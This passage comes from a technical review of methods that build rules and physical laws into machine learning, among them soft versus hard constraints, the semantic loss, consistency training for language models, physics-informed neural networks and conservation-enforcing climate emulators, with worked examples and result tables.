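Chang and colleagues also ran the loop with every penalty weight set to infinity, which makes the rules hard. With 300 labeled citations, soft rules reached 94.32% and hard rules 92.80%. They explain that several correct labelings in the training data break the rules, and a hard rule forces an error on every such text. With only five labeled citations, hard rules scored slightly higher, at 78.18% compared with 77.65%. On advertisements, soft rules scored 0.9 to 2.4 points higher at every training set size.

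The half-point lead for hard rules may be noise, but a plausible explanation is that five citations contain few violations from which to estimate a penalty weight. A second experiment, using a structured perceptron, fits this explanation. With five labeled citations, learning the penalty weights gave 62.28%, while training without the rules and then enforcing them strictly at prediction time gave 68.66%. With 300 labeled citations, learning the weights did better, at 94.57% against 92.58%. A designer with very little data may therefore do better to enforce the rules strictly, even when they have known exceptions.

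To measure each rule's effect, Chang and colleagues applied the rules one at a time, as hard constraints, with five labeled examples. The punctuation rule helped most, raising accuracy on citations from 58.48% to 63.68% without unlabeled texts and from 64.55% to 71.23% with them. The date rule added 3.0 points without unlabeled texts and 2.2 with them. The rule that each field appears once added 0.2 points without them and 1.4 with them.

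Most of the rules about single words made little difference by themselves, though Chang and colleagues found them more useful alongside the rules about whole citations. With unlabeled texts in use, a few rules slightly lowered the score. The rule that a citation starts with an author or editor lowered it by 0.03 points, and the rule that "tech" and "technical" mark a technical report lowered it by 0.12. These differences are too small to show much, except that a plausible rule may not help.

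### Teaching a neural network with rules

A neural network has far more parameters than a hidden Markov model and might absorb rules that the simpler model cannot. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, tried to transfer rules into a network's weights through a "teacher". At each training step they build the teacher from the network's current predictions p, using the projection formula of posterior regularization:

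q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) exp(−C(1 − r(x, y))).

Here r is the rule's truth value, from 0 to 1, and C is the penalty weight, set to 6. The network, or "student", then trains on a mixture of two losses, one for missing the true label and one for differing from the teacher's prediction. The true-label loss counts for more early in training, because a teacher built from an untrained network makes poor predictions.

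Hu and colleagues' best-known rule for sentiment is that in a sentence of the form "A but B", such as "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", the clause after "but" usually decides whether the whole sentence is positive. Suppose the network gives the full sentence a 40% chance of being positive and clause B alone a 90% chance. By their formula for partial truth, r is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95 if the sentence is positive and (2 − 0.9)/2 = 0.55 if it is negative. The difference is 0.4, so the teacher multiplies the odds of "positive" by e^(6 × 0.4), or about 11, which raises its prediction to 88%.

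The rule only links clause B to the whole sentence. The network still has to classify the clause, and if it gets the clause wrong, the teacher carries that mistake over to the whole sentence.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences, accuracy rose from 87.2% for the plain network to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. Training with an ordinary penalty for disagreement between clause and sentence gave only 87.5%, and applying the rule to an already trained network gave 87.9%. On two other review collections, the student gained 0.3 and 0.7 points. These gains are modest, as the student's 1.6 points on the treebank amount to about 29 of 1,821 test sentences. A later re-test also cast doubt on how much of the improvement came from the rule.

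Hu and colleagues also tagged names of people, places and organizations in news text. One set of rules excluded impossible sequences of tags, and another favored the same category for matching items in a list. The student's F1 score rose only from 89.55 to 89.93, while the teacher reached 91.18. The network tagged each word largely independently, so it could not easily store a rule about pairs of tags. As with the citations, getting most of the benefit required applying the rules at prediction time.

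### The semantic loss

Partial truth values have an awkward property: two ways of writing the same rule can produce different penalties. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a penalty that depends only on what the rule means. If a network gives probability p_i to each yes-or-no output i, the semantic loss for a rule α is

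L(α, p) = −log Σ Π p_i Π (1 − p_i).

The sum runs over every combination of outputs that satisfies α. Within each combination, the first product covers the outputs that are "yes" and the second covers those that are "no". The sum is the probability that the outputs would satisfy the rule if each were drawn independently. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements, including that a stricter rule never has a lower loss.

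Suppose exactly one of three outputs must be "yes", and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three permitted combinations then have probabilities of 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024, which add up to 0.582, so the loss is 0.54. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.04, because the rule favors a clear decision. The loss would be just as low if the network were equally sure of a different output, since the rule doesn't indicate which decision is right.

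The semantic loss let a simple network learn from unlabeled images. With 100 labeled pictures of handwritten digits and the rest unlabeled, the network's accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. Retraining the network on its own confident guesses instead lowered accuracy to 72.55%. When every picture was labeled, the semantic loss made no difference.

Most of the 20-point gain apparently came from pushing the network towards confident answers rather than from logical knowledge. When Xu and colleagues tested a standard penalty on uncertainty, with no logical rule in it, the network reached 96.27%.

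Harder rules are a better test. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the edges of the shortest path across a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. The rule required the marked edges to form a real path between the two endpoints. They trained another network to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi, given their ranking of six others. There, the rule required a complete ranking.

| Task and training | Single outputs correct | Rule satisfied | Whole answer correct |
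|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary loss | 85.91% | 6.99% | 5.62% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 83.14% | 69.89% | 28.51% |
| Sushi, ordinary loss | 75.78% | 2.72% | 1.01% |
| Sushi, with semantic loss | 72.43% | 55.28% | 13.59% |

The networks gave many more correct answers, though their accuracy on single outputs fell by about three points. Validity also became a weaker sign of correctness. About 80% of valid paths were correct with the ordinary loss, but only about 41% were correct with the semantic loss. Someone who checked outputs only against the rule would therefore have been misled more often with the semantic loss.

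A constraint can help more when the network would otherwise break the rule often. In the 2026 tests of *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, the semantic loss helped most on sudoku, where the unconstrained network's consistency with the rules was 0.11, compared with above 0.98 on several simpler tasks.

The sum in the formula can have an enormous number of terms. Xu and colleagues convert each rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications, which lets them compute the loss and its slope in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, the circuit is very hard to build. Text generation adds another difficulty because each word depends on the words before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) addresses this by computing the loss only over texts close to one the model has just produced. The method reduced toxic output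 from GPT-2 more than earlier training methods did.

### Consistent answers from language models

A language model's answers to separate questions can contradict one another. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) asked Llama 2 70B whether an albatross is an organism and, separately, whether an albatross is not an organism. It answered "true" both times. They apply the semantic loss to such answers by treating the probability of "yes" after a question as the probability of a fact and using the rules to connect the facts.

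For the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal", the only forbidden combination is "flower" with "not mortal". With p₁ for "flower" and p₂ for "mortal", the loss is

−log[1 − p₁(1 − p₂)].

At p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, the loss is about 0.99. Training can reduce it by raising p₂, as intended, or by lowering p₁, the probability that daffodils are flowers, which can make the model more consistent but less accurate. Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding the known fact that daffodils are flowers to the rule. The only permitted combination is then "flower" and "mortal", and the loss becomes −log(p₁p₂).

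An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), tested this on Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The training set had 1,072 facts about seven entities, and the test set had 12,636 facts about 85 entities. The model was trained on the rules and the facts that serve as premises, but not on facts that appear only as conclusions. Its F1 score on the test facts rose from 0.81 to 0.96, and the share of applicable rules that its answers satisfied rose from 0.83 to 0.99. A system that instead corrected the model's answers with an external logic solver scored 0.91 on both measures.

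Ordinary fine-tuning on the same premises had an F1 score of only 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. In a fairer comparison, both methods received a random tenth of all the training facts. Fine-tuning then scored 0.91 for accuracy and 0.90 for consistency, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for training with the rules. With three-quarters of the facts, the two methods were equally consistent and fine-tuning was slightly more accurate. The rules helped most when they supplied facts missing from the training data.

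Written rules can also be false. One of the paper's example rules is that birds can fly. This rule would penalize a model for correctly answering that penguins cannot fly.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a loop much like constraint-driven learning but start with no correct labels at all. The task might be to mark proposed solutions to math problems as true or false. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels D with the highest value of

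U(D) = α × predictability(D) − contradictions(D).

Predictability is the sum, over all examples, of the log-probability that a pretrained language model assigns to each label given all the other labeled examples. It is high when the labels follow one concept the model already has. Very general rules define the contradictions: two different answers to a problem cannot both be true, and if response A is better than B, then B is not better than A.

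The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks an example, assigns it the label the model gives the highest probability given the other labeled examples, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if U rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it escape a poor start. The model is then fine-tuned on the resulting labels.

The logical penalty is very small, because Wen and colleagues usually begin with α = 50, which makes one counted contradiction matter only as much as a drop of 0.02 in log-probability. They report that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair step. In practice, the repair step enforces the logic far more than the soft penalty does.

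The next table compares test accuracy after fine-tuning on supplied labels and on labels from the search. The supplied labels are the benchmark's correct answers in the first two rows and crowdsourced human judgments, one per pair of responses, in the third. The last column gives the accuracy of contrast-consistent search, an older method that uses only logical consistency to look for a pattern in a network's internal activity.

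| Task | Supplied labels | Labels from the search | Consistency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking math solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Logic alone does poorly because many features of a text other than its truth can satisfy the same rules. In Wen and colleagues' method, the logical rules mainly prevent a degenerate solution in which every example gets the same label and all the labels predict one another perfectly. When they removed the rules, accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task, but on the task of comparing responses the search almost always ended in that solution.

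They also used the method at larger scale to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, as judged by another reward model. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

Wen and colleagues designed one experiment to make their method fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to label which of two poems was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing, since the pretrained model does not associate mentioning the sun with a poem's quality. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that accounts for both the method's successes and this failure. They analyze a close relative of Wen and colleagues' objective and show that searching for mutually predictable answers amounts to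 preferring answers that are simple as measured by the pretrained model. Their guarantee on accuracy is strongest when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the correct answers. The model had not learned the sun preference, so a person would have had to supply it through a rule or labeled examples.

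## Putting physical laws in the loss

Many of the rules in the last two sections had exceptions, but physical laws are often exact enough to write as differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change. The heat equation, for example, relates how quickly the temperature changes at a point in a metal bar to how temperature varies around that point. A physics-informed neural network is trained both to fit data and to minimize how far its output departs from a given differential equation.

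Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the name and the standard form of the method, which they published as a journal article in 2019. The network takes a time t and a position x and outputs an estimate u(t, x) of, say, the temperature there. Its loss has up to three terms:

loss = data error + boundary error + λ × mean squared residual.

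The data error compares u with measurements, and the boundary error compares it with known values at the edges of the region and at the starting time. The residual is the amount by which a candidate solution fails to satisfy the equation at a point, and the third term averages its square over many sampled points. The solution can be unknown at these points, so they serve the same purpose as the untagged sentences in posterior regularization. Raissi and colleagues in effect set λ to 1.

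### An example by hand

Take the equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1, whose exact solution is e^(−t). In place of a network, try a straight line that starts at the right value, u = 1 + at, for t between 0 and 1. The residual is u′ + u = a + 1 + at. Averaging its square over the interval gives

(a + 1)² + a(a + 1) + a²/3 = 7a²/3 + 3a + 1.

The derivative of this expression with respect to a is 14a/3 + 3, which is zero at a = −9/14. The line therefore ends at u(1) = 5/14, or about 0.357, while the true value is about 0.368. The calculation used only the equation and the starting value.

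The smallest mean squared residual is 1/28 rather than zero, because no straight line solves the equation. A quadratic, u = 1 + at + bt², is more flexible and does better. Its best values are a ≈ −0.943 and b ≈ 0.311, which give u(1) ≈ 0.3682, against a true value of 0.3679. A neural network is far more flexible than either the line or the quadratic.

Computing a network's residual requires the derivatives of its output with respect to t and x. Automatic differentiation finds them by applying the chain rule to each operation in the network. For a network with a single unit, u = tanh(wt + b), it gives u′ = w(1 − u²), which is exact apart from rounding. For the equation u′ + u = 0, the residual is w(1 − u²) + u, and a second pass of the chain rule gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to w and b. The method needs no grid, unlike most standard solvers.

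Raissi and colleagues tried this on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens until it is almost a jump:

u_t + u u_x − (0.01/π) u_xx = 0.

The subscripts denote derivatives. The network had 3,021 parameters. With 100 known values at the start and edges and 10,000 sampled points, it reached a relative error (the size of the error divided by that of the solution) of 0.067% after about a minute of training. But the results were erratic. With the same number of known values, the error was 6.6% for 2,000 sampled points and 27% for 4,000.

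### Estimating unknown coefficients

Burgers' equation was a forward problem, in which the equation is fully known but its solution is not. In an inverse problem, someone has measurements and knows the form of the equation but not its coefficients. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis address inverse problems in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017).

Suppose the equation is u′ = −ku with k unknown, u starts at 1, and a measurement gives u(1) = 0.6. The straight line through both values has slope a = −0.4. Its mean squared residual over [0, 1] is 0.16 − 0.64k + 0.653k², which is smallest at k ≈ 0.49, close to the true rate of 0.51. In practice, training adjusts the network and the coefficient k together.

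Advocates of physics-informed networks make their strongest case on inverse problems, such as estimating k from measurements. A standard solver needs a value for k before it starts, so estimating k usually means running the solver again for each new guess. A physics-informed network treats k as one more parameter to fit and can use scattered, noisy measurements. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) are otherwise critical of the method but accept that it has had some success on inverse problems, though they add that it does not appear to do better than grid-based alternatives.

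### Why training fails when the equation is right

A correct equation does not guarantee a good result. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested the method on problems with known solutions. One was convection,

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0,

in which a wave travels at speed β without changing shape. If the wave starts as sin(x), the solution is sin(x − βt). The network learned this for small β and failed for larger values, even after extensive tuning. It also failed on a reaction equation, which describes growth towards a limit, and on a reaction-diffusion equation, which adds spreading at a rate ν.

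They tried two remedies. In the first, a curriculum, they trained the network at a low β, then used the resulting weights to start training at a slightly higher β, and so on up to the target. In the second, which they call sequence-to-sequence learning, they trained the network on one short stretch of time, then used its prediction at the end of it as the starting condition for the next. The table gives relative errors for time steps of 0.1 and a reaction coefficient of 5.

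| Equation | Remedy | Error without remedy | Error with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | Curriculum | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| Convection, β = 30 | Curriculum | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| Convection, β = 40 | Curriculum | 96.1% | 5.3% |
| Reaction-diffusion, ν = 2 | Time steps | 50.7% | 1.2% |
| Reaction-diffusion, ν = 4 | Time steps | 88.4% | 1.6% |
| Reaction-diffusion, ν = 6 | Time steps | 96.0% | 1.7% |

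A network that output zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so ordinary training had learned almost nothing in the worst cases.

The curriculum used the same network and ended with the same loss, and it found weights with an error of 2% at β = 30. The network could therefore express the solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues also plotted the loss around the trained weights. The surface was smooth at β = 1 and became rugged as β grew.

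The penalty made the loss surface rugged. Lowering λ smoothed the surface, but then the network no longer satisfied the equation. Raising λ always brought the answer closer to the rule in the one-parameter example at the start of this report, but here it can leave training stuck far from any good solution.

One plausible cause of failure is that any constant also satisfies the convection equation. A network can fit the starting wave, flatten it soon afterwards, and break the equation only during the transition. This would fit the results of Krishnapriyan and colleagues, whose network lost the solution after a certain time. Short time steps make this failure less likely because the network has to get each stretch right before it moves on. Standard solvers also advance in time steps.

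In *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks*, Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) had identified another cause, that the gradients of the loss terms can differ greatly in size. Differentiation magnifies errors in rapidly varying functions. If u is wrong by ε sin(Cx), its second derivative is wrong by −C²ε sin(Cx). With C = 10, the squared error in the second derivative is 10,000 times the squared error in u, so training mostly reduces the residual and neglects the boundary conditions.

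Neglecting the boundary matters because a differential equation alone rarely has a single solution. Every function of the form c·e^(−t), including zero, satisfies u′ = −u exactly, and only the boundary error distinguishes c = 1 from the rest. On the Helmholtz equation, which describes standing waves, an ordinary network had an error of about 18% and fitted the boundary poorly.

Wang, Teng and Perdikaris multiplied the boundary error by a weight that they recomputed during training. The weight is a running average of the ratio of the residual term's largest gradient to the boundary term's average gradient, so using it is equivalent to lowering λ whenever the residual dominates. This reweighting cut the error to 1.3%, and a redesigned network brought it to 0.4%. But rebalancing does not always work. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that no choice of λ fixed the failure on convection at high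 speeds.

### Ill-conditioning and better optimizers

A loss is ill-conditioned when it is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. For example, gradient descent with step size η on the loss ½(10,000x² + y²) multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η at each step, so x grows without limit if η is above 0.0002. Even at that limit, y shrinks by only 0.02% per step and takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

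Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Training PINNs*, measured the curvature of the loss for trained physics-informed networks. The steepest directions had curvatures above 1,000 for a reaction equation, 10,000 for convection and 100,000 for a wave equation, while many other directions were almost flat. The residual term caused most of this unevenness. They proved that for linear equations with an ill-conditioned differential operator, conditioning gets worse as the number of sampled points grows. They also argue that any method penalizing departures from a known physical law will face the same difficulty.

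Slow progress in the flat directions is a problem because a roughly trained network usually isn't accurate enough. For convection, a loss of 0.001 corresponded to an error of about 10%, and the loss had to fall to 0.00001 before the error reached 1%. For the reaction equation, some networks had an error of about 100% even though their loss was near zero.

Rathore and colleagues compared several optimizers. Adam, a popular form of gradient descent, adapts the step size for each parameter. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from recent steps and takes longer steps where the loss is flat. NysNewton-CG, their own method, uses curvature more directly but takes 5 to 322 times as long per step as L-BFGS. The table gives each optimizer's lowest relative error.

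| Optimizer | Convection | Reaction | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 6.0% | 2.1% | 34.9% |
| L-BFGS | 0.8% | 3.8% | 33.5% |
| Adam, then L-BFGS | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Adam, L-BFGS, then NysNewton-CG | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The equations and the networks stayed the same, so much of the original error came from incomplete training.

*Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by changing the loss rather than the optimizer. It adds a small penalty that ties the network to noisy estimates of the solution u. A penalty on the values of u involves no derivatives, so it can add curvature in directions where the residual term is nearly flat.

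### Comparisons with standard solvers

Even a well-trained network may be a poor choice if an older method is faster. The finite element method divides a region into small cells, approximates the solution with a simple function on each cell, and solves for all the functions together. *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with the original form of the physics-informed network on several equations.

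For the Poisson equation, which can describe steady heat flow, the network generally took 10 to 1,000 times as long to train as the finite element method took to solve the problem. The finite element method was also more accurate overall in one and two dimensions, but most networks matched or exceeded its accuracy in three. A trained network was also 100 to 1,000 times faster at computing values at new points in that test.

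The largest gap was on the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes materials separating into distinct regions. Finite elements were 100,000 to a million times faster than the networks. Grossmann and colleagues had to multiply the starting-condition error by 1,000 and train on it alone for 7,000 rounds to get the network to learn the solution. When they made the boundaries between regions ten times sharper, every network failed, while the finite element method still worked.

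In these tests, the older method did better in low dimensions, where grids are practical. A grid with 100 points per side has a million points in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. Grossmann and colleagues found that the network needed no more computation in three dimensions than in two, and they think such networks may be useful where grids are impossible. They did not test that case or the improved training methods described above.

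McGreivy and Hakim examined the wider literature on solving fluid equations with machine learning. They found 76 articles reporting that machine learning beat a standard solver, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast but rough network with a slow, highly accurate solver, although the solver would also run faster at lower accuracy. Others chose an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard solver did better in seven. One claimed speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7 times.

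McGreivy and Hakim excluded physics-informed networks from the 79% figure because they considered it well known that standard methods beat these networks on forward problems, often by orders of magnitude. They used a separate random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed networks for fluids to look for reporting bias. Only 7 reported speed relative to a standard solver anywhere in the text. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 mentioned it in the abstract.

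This suggests that researchers tend to leave out unfavorable comparisons, though some of the 60 articles may have had aims other than speed. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence, not proof, of reporting bias. Their review also excludes inverse problems, so it provides little evidence about the advocates' strongest case.

### Searching for unstable singularities

Some problems are hard for standard solvers too. A fluid equation forms a singularity if smooth starting conditions lead to infinite gradients in a finite time. A stable singularity still forms if the starting conditions change slightly, but an unstable one does not. A simulation that steps through time will almost always miss an unstable singularity because the simulation's rounding errors grow exponentially.

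Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, avoided stepping through time. They looked for solutions that keep the same shape while shrinking towards a point and blowing up at t = 1:

u(x, t) = (1 − t)^k Φ(y), where y = x / (1 − t)^(1+s).

Substituting this into the fluid equation removes time and leaves an equation for the fixed profile Φ. Smooth profiles seem to exist only for isolated values of the scaling rate s. The network represents Φ, and the search is for a profile and a value of s that together bring the residual close to zero.

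Only part of the knowledge was a soft constraint. Wang, Bennani and colleagues built symmetries and the profile's behavior at infinity into the network, so training could not violate them. After early runs on two of the equations suggested that the solution vanished faster near the origin than the known symmetries required, they built that in too.

They found Adam and L-BFGS too imprecise, so they used a Gauss-Newton optimizer. It treats each residual as a linear function of the parameters and solves for the step that would minimize the sum of squares. In the hand example, the residual really is linear in a, so one step from any starting value gives a = −9/14. The method uses a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is feasible for these networks because they have at most tens of thousands of parameters, but not for a large language model. For some profiles, they then trained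 a second network to correct the first one's remaining error.

The measure of accuracy was the largest residual anywhere on a dense grid of test points. Earlier physics-informed networks had residuals of about 10⁻³ on the Boussinesq equations, which model flows driven by differences in density. The new networks reduced this to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and revealed three unstable singularities, plus a fourth that remains unconfirmed. They revealed three more in equations for flow through porous material. For two profiles of a simpler one-dimensional model, the residual fell to about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

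A small residual does not prove that a true solution exists nearby. Wang, Bennani and colleagues checked each unstable profile by counting the independent ways a small disturbance would grow. As they expected, the nth unstable profile had n such ways. A proof requires a separate argument with rigorous bounds on every error. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou gave such a proof for a stable singularity of the Boussinesq and Euler equations in a region with a boundary. According to a University of Cambridge talk abstract, they combined mathematical analysis of a numerically constructed profile with a computer-assisted proof of its stability. Physics-informed networks had also found an approximate profile for this singularity, but that did not itself prove that the singularity exists.

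In Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems*, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on both network searches, attributes their success to the fact that a network needs fewer free parameters than other representations of a solution, which makes the search more efficient. Other representations may also be suitable. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (2026) uses adaptive discretizations for the search, while *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) continues with networks.

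The 2025 work does not contradict McGreivy and Hakim. Wang, Bennani and colleagues cite their warning, say they are not offering a general-purpose solver, and make no claim about speed. McGreivy and Hakim recommended testing machine learning on scientifically important problems that are unsolved or very laborious to solve by standard methods, and whose answers can be checked. The search for singularities meets all three conditions.

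In 2025, it was still unknown whether solutions to the Euler equations could form a singularity from smooth initial conditions without a boundary or an outside force. AI-assisted work in 2026 proved that they can, using a different method. One proof repeatedly amplifies small, localized oscillations in a smooth flow, rather than starting from a profile found by a physics-informed network.

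## The case for enforcing constraints exactly

A physics-informed network with a small residual still violates its equation slightly almost everywhere. Critics of penalties object that nobody can say in advance how large the violation will be on a new input. An engineer knows for certain that energy is conserved, but a penalty turns that knowledge into a preference that training can sacrifice for a better fit to the data.

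Small violations can also build up. A simulator feeds each prediction back in as its next input, so if every step adds 0.1% to the energy, the total is about 2.7 times its correct value after 1,000 steps. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) treats this drift as a more serious flaw in penalties than the difficulty of balancing the loss terms. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) adds that violations can persist when data are scarce and the system is highly nonlinear, which is often when people most need stated knowledge.

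### What a penalty controls

The size of a violation depends on which inputs one checks and whether one reports the average or the worst case. The inputs may be the training data, test data from the same source, or data of a kind that training did not cover, such as the weather of a warmer climate. If a model satisfies a law exactly in 990 cases out of 1,000 and misses it by 5 units in the other ten, the average violation is 0.05 units and the worst is 5.

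A penalty directly controls only the average violation on the training inputs. With plenty of varied data, the average on test data will usually be similar, but the worst violation may be far larger. The penalty provides no guarantee outside the training distribution, because training never computed the violation there. Designers can add unlabeled inputs from a new region or penalize the largest violation instead of the mean, but neither method ensures that the constraint holds on inputs they didn't think to include.

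A requirement on an average can sometimes force every output to satisfy a rule. *Posterior Regularized Bayesian Neural Network Incorporating Soft and Hard Knowledge Constraints* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2022) scores an output 0 if it satisfies a rule and below 0 if it does not. No output can score above 0, so the average can be at least 0 only if every output scores 0. The verb rule doesn't work this way, because a labeling with two verbs can make up for one with none. Huang and colleagues also define a weaker version, which limits the probability of breaking the rule to ε. With ε = 0.01, one output in 100 may still break the rule, by any amount. Both versions apply only where the designer imposes the rule, and training still has to find a solution that meets them.

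### Three ways to rule out violations

The first way is to use an architecture that can only produce valid outputs. The straight line u = 1 + at in the previous section was an example, because u(0) = 1 whatever the value of a. Replacing a with a neural network N(t) gives u = 1 + t·N(t), which can take almost any shape and still starts at 1. Similarly, the network in *Adaptive Hard-Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Boundary-Constrained PDE Solving* (2026) satisfies the known boundary values exactly, while the rest of the physics remains a penalty.

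The second way is a projection, which replaces an invalid output with the nearest valid one. Suppose a network predicts three heat fluxes of 50, 30 and 26, and their total is known to be 100. The predictions add up to 106. To find the closest values z that add up to 100, minimize

(z₁ − 50)² + (z₂ − 30)² + (z₃ − 26)²

subject to z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 100. At the minimum, all three fluxes shift by the same amount, so each loses a third of the excess, and the result is 48, 28 and 24.

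If the true fluxes are 50, 28 and 22, the projection reduces the sum of squared errors from 20 to 8. The reduction of 12 equals the squared distance between the original and projected predictions. This equality always holds for a linear constraint like this one if the truth satisfies the constraint. But a single output can get worse. The first flux was exactly right before the projection and is off by 2 afterwards.

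Nonlinear laws and inequalities rarely have such a simple formula. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025) built a network layer that solves the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that the nearest valid point has to satisfy. They compared their network with an ordinary one and a physics-informed one on problems including a simulation of a real chemical process. Their network satisfied the constraints to the limit of the computer's arithmetic and removed the need to balance the data error against the physics error.

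The third way, constrained decoding, applies to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software that reads a model's output often needs it in a strict format such as JSON, which puts named fields inside braces. At each step, the decoder finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid text, sets the probability of all others to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, α. If two tokens are permitted, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, then α is 0.4 and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25.

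Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that this is a KL projection onto the permitted tokens, with a divergence of log(1/α), or about 0.92 nats here. Posterior regularization uses the same kind of projection, but here it is applied to one token at a time and with no slack.

Enforcing a constraint token by token can distort the result. Suppose a model begins a text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of its continuations after B are. The decoder permits A because a valid text could still follow, then forces the model into one of the rare valid continuations. About 90% of the outputs therefore begin with A, compared with about 8% of the valid texts the model would write without the constraint.

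### Conservation laws in a climate model

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) compared soft and hard constraints on the same task. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to show individual clouds, so they need a separate estimate of how clouds and rising air move heat and water. The team trained networks to copy these effects from a finer simulation of an ocean-covered planet. Each network took 304 numbers describing a column of air and produced more than 200 outputs. The training and test sets had 42 million samples each.

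The outputs should conserve energy, water, infrared radiation and sunlight in every column. An ordinary network conserves none of them exactly. Beucler and colleagues warn that the spurious energy could exceed the extra heating from greenhouse gases over a long simulation.

Their loss-constrained network minimizes

α × violation + (1 − α) × prediction error,

where both terms are mean squares. This is equivalent to a penalty weight of λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.01 gives a λ of about 0.01 and α = 0.99 gives 99.

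The architecture-constrained network predicts all but four of the outputs directly. Four fixed layers then compute the others from the conservation laws:

1. The sunlight absorbed at the surface is the net sunlight entering at the top of the column minus what the air absorbs.
2. The infrared flux at the surface follows from the flux at the top and the infrared heating of the air.
3. The humidity change in the lowest layer of air is whatever balances the water budget.
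4. The temperature change in the lowest layer is whatever balances the energy budget, given the first three results.

The loss covers all the outputs, so training adjusts the network with these layers in place. The table gives results on the test set, in squared watts per square meter.

| Network | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Unconstrained | 149 | 90 |
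| Loss-constrained, α = 0.01 | 151 | 38 |
| Loss-constrained, α = 0.99 | 380 | 3.0 |
| Architecture-constrained | 152 | 0.00000000085 |

A small penalty more than halved the violation with almost no loss of accuracy, but the remaining mean square of 38 still corresponds to a typical violation of about 6 watts per square meter. The violation also varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 28. Raising α to 0.99 reduced the typical violation to about 1.7 watts per square meter, but at that setting the network was less accurate than linear regression. The architecture-constrained network almost eliminated the violation, and its error was only 2% higher than the unconstrained network's.

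Under the hard constraint, the outputs computed from the conservation laws had larger errors than comparable outputs, probably because they absorb the errors of all the other outputs. Giving the less accurate outputs about twice the weight in the loss removed most of this bias but slightly raised the overall error.

Computing these outputs only after training was usually worse than making the constraint part of the network during training. In one comparison by Beucler and colleagues, the squared error of one such output was 240 when it was computed afterwards and 44 when the constraint was part of the network. The overall error differed by less than 3%.

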